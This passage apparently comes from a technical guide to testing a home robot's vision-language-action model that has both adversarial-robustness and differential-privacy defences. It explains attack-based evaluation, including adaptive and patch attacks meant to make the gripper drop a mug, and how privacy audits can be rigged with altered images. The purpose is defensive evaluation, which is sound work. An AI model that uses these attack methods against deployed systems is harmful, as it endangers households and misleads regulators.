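For the VLA model, noise-tolerant pretraining on public robot demonstrations is the more promising first step, because DPAdapter's gains were largest on the smallest private dataset. Wang and colleagues tested DPAdapter only on image classifiers, so the maker would need to compare it with ordinary pretraining on public robot data before using any privacy budget on the 10,000 private demonstrations.

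## Testing a model that has both defences

Each defence can change the other's results, so the kitchen robot's maker has to measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy, leakage of training data and closed-loop success together. The maker has no published robot test to copy.

### Four models, with the same effort spent on each

The smallest useful experiment trains four models from the same starting weights on the same data: one with no defence, one with only adversarial training, one with only differentially private training, and one with both. If their clean accuracies are 90%, 84%, 81% and 70%, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 6 points without privacy and by 11 points with it. A developer who compared only the first and last models would see a 20-point loss but could not tell which defence to relax.

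The maker also can't assume that adding a defence adds protection. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and found that many methods combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist stronger attacks. The noise in DP-SGD can weaken gradient attacks, so a model trained with both defences could have this problem.

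Both adversarially trained models need the same γ, and both private models need the same (ε, δ). All four models should get the same number of tuning runs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each, since Bu and Zhang's robust accuracies varied by more than 50 points with the learning rate alone. Each model needs at least three random seeds, which makes at least twelve training runs. Ready-made tools don't yet support this comparison. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, did not support adversarial training and DP-SGD in the same model.

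The kitchen robot's maker would find it worth training a fifth model, with no defences, and stopping it early, when its accuracy matches the private model's. Membership inference depends heavily on how closely a model fits its training data, so *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared fine-tuning methods at similar validation loss. If the early-stopped model leaks no more in the tests than the private one, DP-SGD has brought a formal guarantee but no measurable extra protection.

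Like tuning runs, the private runs in this comparison use up privacy budget if they train on the families' recordings. It is better to run the comparison on staged kitchens and train only the final model on recordings from the real homes.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because researchers kept overestimating robustness with badly tuned PGD. AutoAttack has four parts:

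- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of 2γ and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss stops improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed at one wrong class after another.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which changes square blocks of pixels at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients.

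The second loss deals with a common cause of gradient masking. Suppose a classifier scores the right class 10, the next class 8 and the third 2. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its answers, but the probability of a wrong class falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein instead use

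−(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

which is −0.25 for both sets of scores. The formula needs at least three classes, so it fails for a network that answers only "person" or "no person". *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran into zero gradients in two-class networks that read voting ballots, and used a modified version of the loss.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models. AutoAttack, or a version of it that takes slightly more computation, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But it can miss attacks that would succeed, and Croce and Hein call it a minimal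 test. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble a set of attacks, which found a lower robust accuracy than the best known test for 29 of 45 ranked defences.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70. Robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but only 30 images survive both. Testing more images makes the estimate more precise. Torp and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%.

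### Attacks designed for the model

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests without one to be of very limited use. Nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already withstood some adaptive attack, often one borrowed from work on a different defence.

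The right attack depends on what the robot runs. If it averages its predictions over noisy copies of each image, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. If it compresses or rounds the image before passing it to the network, the gradient through that step is useless, so the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and treats it as having changed nothing in the backward pass. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a compression defence that looked strong against ordinary gradient attacks but failed against approximations of this kind.

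The hard part of testing a control policy is deciding what the attack should maximise. Tramèr and colleagues warn that many failed tests used a loss that was a poor proxy for the attacker's goal. An attack that raises the error of every action might only make the arm wobble as it carries a mug to the sink. An attacker who wants to break the mug would push the policy towards one action, such as opening the gripper halfway there. AutoAttack assumes a classifier and small changes to every pixel, so to test patches the maker has to write its own attack and try many positions, angles and lighting conditions.

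Random disturbances are no substitute for adversarial attacks in testing, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that make a model fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that happens once in a billion inputs.

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. The four-model experiment supplies three source models for free. If examples computed on the model with adversarial training alone fool the doubly defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is failing, probably because of gradient masking. Other signs of masking are:

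- The gradient is exactly zero for many inputs.
- Square Attack or plain random search beats PGD, or one-step FGSM beats many-step PGD.
- Robust accuracy doesn't fall steadily as γ grows. At γ = 128 an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so any accuracy above chance at that radius means the attack is broken.

The maker should expect to see some of these in a private model, since Boenisch and colleagues found gradient masking in their private models. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that TRADES can also produce gradient masking at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β. DP-SGD often requires unusual batch sizes and learning rates.

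### What a privacy guarantee permits

The privacy inequality caps the true positive rate of any membership inference attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The table gives the ceiling when δ is negligible.

| ε | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% |
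| 8 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

At ε = 8 and a 0.1% false positive rate, the right side is 2.98, which no rate can exceed. A test at this false positive rate can therefore contradict a claim of ε = 2 but not one of ε = 8.

Turned round, the inequality converts an attack's success into a lower bound on the real ε:

ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

An attack that identifies 5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate implies that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, so a maker's claim of ε = 2 would be false. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses this reasoning to find errors in software libraries for private training.

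A test with 100 non-member demonstrations is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, since even a true rate of 3% would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. To expect ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%, the test would need 10,000 non-member demonstrations, as many as the kitchen robot's whole training set contains.

### Turning an attack into an audit

In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks the model and reports the lower bound with a confidence level. Most auditors plant canaries, which are unusual records made for the purpose. For the kitchen robot, a canary could be a staged demonstration in which the instruction is "close the drawer" and the arm lifts a cup. If the privacy unit is the demonstration, each canary must be a whole demonstration.

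The traditional method trains many models with one canary and many without it. Each model gives one independent piece of evidence, but audits of this kind have used 1,000 or more training runs, far too many for a VLA model. In a one-run audit, the auditor makes many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, trains once, and then guesses the coin flips from the finished model. The canaries share a model, so their scores are correlated and the usual statistics don't apply. The one-run method gets round this with a proof that covers correlated scores. When δ is negligible, the number of correct guesses is no higher than if each guess were an independent trial with probability

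e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

of being right.

Suppose the auditor decides in advance to guess on the 100 canaries with the most extreme scores, and gets 97 right. With 95% confidence, the chance of a correct guess is at least 92.4%. This gives ε ≥ ln(0.924 / 0.076) = 2.5, so a claimed ε of 2 would fail the audit.

A small audit can demonstrate only a small ε, though. Even if an auditor guessed all 200 coin flips correctly, the lower bound on ε would be only about 4.2. Demonstrating ε = 8 would take about 8,900 correct guesses in a row. Even if Peng and colleagues' perfect attack on 200 demonstrations had been a proper audit, it could not have contradicted a claim of ε = 5. A robot maker who publishes an "audited ε of 1" from a few hundred canaries therefore tells readers little unless it also states the number of canaries.

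Many published audits also have a statistical error. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that auditors often try many score thresholds or numbers of guesses and report the highest bound, which favours results inflated by chance. In simulations with a known true value, bounds with a stated 95% confidence exceeded that value in up to 19.4% of audits. When they recomputed published audits with valid methods, the bounds shrank by 5% to 93%. For a one-run audit of a network with ε = 1, the average bound fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

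They recommend a five-fold method as a reasonable default. The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses the threshold on one part and computes the bound on the other four, then repeats this for each part. Each bound has 99% confidence, so the auditor can report the largest with 95% confidence. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing any scores, because picking the best of several valid methods brings the error back.

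### Reading an audited ε

Audit results depend heavily on what the auditor can see. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, separate audits by whether the auditor sees every intermediate model or only the final one, and by whether the canary is an input or a gradient the auditor chooses. They consider the final model with an input canary the most realistic case. This matches someone who buys the kitchen robot and copies its weights.

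An auditor looking for software errors should take the other extreme and observe every noisy update. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Let's Ask Gauss*, measuring how far each update points along each canary's gradient. The sum of these measurements over a training run is a score with a nearly bell-shaped distribution. The method compares the distributions for included and excluded canaries directly, without reducing each score to a yes-or-no guess. On CIFAR-10 with a stated ε of 8, it gave a lower bound of about 6.7 from one run, against 4.7 and 3.3 for earlier one-run methods. A correct implementation should give a bound close to the stated ε but not above it, so a tight audit is a sensitive check for bugs.

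A low audited ε is much weaker evidence. Modi and colleagues show this with their own defence, which drops the most unusual records during training. The proven ε stays the same, but the audited ε falls almost to zero. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the model leaks less or that current canaries are the wrong test. The defence works by spotting records that look like canaries, so I would want to see it tested on ordinary records before relying on it. The unusual records it drops from a home robot's data may also include the only demonstrations with a wheelchair user in the room.

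The choice of attack matters just as much for leakage figures without a formal bound. Marek and colleagues privately fine-tuned language models at ε = 8 on text unlike their pretraining data. One attack had an average AUC of 0.51, which alone would suggest almost no leakage. A stronger attack, which compares the model with a copy trained on other data, scored 0.73 on the same models.

Some of their figures also look too high. The stronger attack scored 0.80 on one model at ε = 0.1, which raises the same doubts about the data split and the stated ε as Xu and colleagues' AUC of 0.97. A quick way to check the data split is to run the attack on the model before fine-tuning. It should score 0.50, as it did on OpenVLA.

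### How many robot trials

Closed-loop tests are essential because offline scores can miss failures. Lechner and colleagues found this when their gesture-controlled robot misread the operator far more often after adversarial training. The tests are slow, and robot researchers usually run too few.

If the kitchen robot succeeds in 35 of 50 trials, its measured success rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of

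1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.127

or about 13 points either way. With ten trials the range is wider still. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates intervals for ten trials, and 7 successes are consistent with any true rate from 40% to 89%.

Comparing two models takes many more trials than measuring one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true success rates and *p̄* their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

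[1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 356 trials per model for telling 60% from 70%. For a drop from 70% to 65%, the formula gives about 1,377. Four models would need some 5,500 trials, which at two minutes each is 23 working days of eight hours. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for resolving differences below 10 points, but by this formula 100 trials are too few even for a 10-point difference on a single task.

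Starting every model from the same object positions and comparing the results pair by pair can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If two models disagree in only 15% of the starting positions, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point drop. Pairing works best in a simulator, where the starting positions can match exactly.

Scoring partial progress, such as whether the arm reached, grasped and lifted the mug, also reduces the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with a sequential test, which lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would give false positives, for much the same reason that picking the best audit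 threshold does.

These counts assume independent trials. If the robot does several chores without a reset, a cup spilled in one chore affects the next, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) advises treating the whole run as one observation. A thousand trials of one trained model also don't show how a model trained with a different random seed would perform, so the maker should spread the trials over all three seeds.

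*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a reference protocol that guards against bias. The experimenters write down the criteria for success before the trials, run the models in random order within a session, and have someone score the runs without knowing which model produced them. The maker needs to test each model without an attack and with a patch or object computed against that model, since a patch made for the undefended model is a weak test of the others.

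### Attacks that use both weaknesses

An attacker can use adversarial examples to infer which images were in the training data. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) count the steps an attack needs to change the model's answer. Training images usually need more steps than new ones, so a high count suggests that the image was in the training data. On CIFAR-100 this method did about as well as attacks based on the model's confidence, and one version needs only the model's final answer. I expect the signal to be stronger after adversarial training, so the leakage test should include this kind of attack. The attack can't exceed the limit set by a valid (ε, δ) guarantee, but it can reveal more of the leakage within that limit.

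Small changes to images can also corrupt a privacy audit. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) run PGD in reverse, changing an image by as little as 2 pixel steps to make the network more confident in the right answer. Several membership attacks then mistake new images for training images. A household could use this to claim falsely that a company had trained on its footage. A dishonest manufacturer could add such images to the audit's non-members, which would raise the attack's false positive rate and make a leaky model look private.

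Gao and colleagues detect the altered images by their loss gradients with respect to the pixels, which are smaller than those of real training images. More simply, the auditor can finalize the set of test recordings before training ends, because the alteration requires access to the finished model.

### What a report should state

A buyer or regulator needs enough detail to redo the calculations and repeat the attacks. For a robot model with both defences, the report should state:

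1. The privacy unit, the largest number of units that any household, visitor or operator contributed, and the guarantee that each of them ends up with.
2. ε and δ, whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or swapping a record, and the sampling rate, sampling method, noise multiplier, clipping norm, number of steps and divisor.
3. The privacy accountant and the exact version of the training library. Wang and colleagues found that Opacus changed its divisor between versions, and that only the 1.5 releases round it down.
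4. All public data used in pretraining, and whether ε includes the tuning runs.
5. What the attacker may change (γ, or the size and position of a patch) and what the attacker knows about the model.
6. The results of all four models on all four measures, with the number of tuning runs and the spread across seeds.
7. Robust accuracy at several radii under AutoAttack, an adaptive attack, a transfer attack and a gradient-free attack, counting an input as robust only if it survives them all.
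8. The true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate, the numbers of members and non-members, and the same attack's score before fine-tuning.
9. The audited lower bound next to the proven ε, with its confidence level, the number and type of canaries, what the auditor could see, and how the auditor chose the threshold.
10. Closed-loop successes and trials as counts, with and without an attack, along with the success criteria and the smallest drop that the number of trials could have detected.
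11. Every attack that succeeded, and every planned test that the maker did not run.
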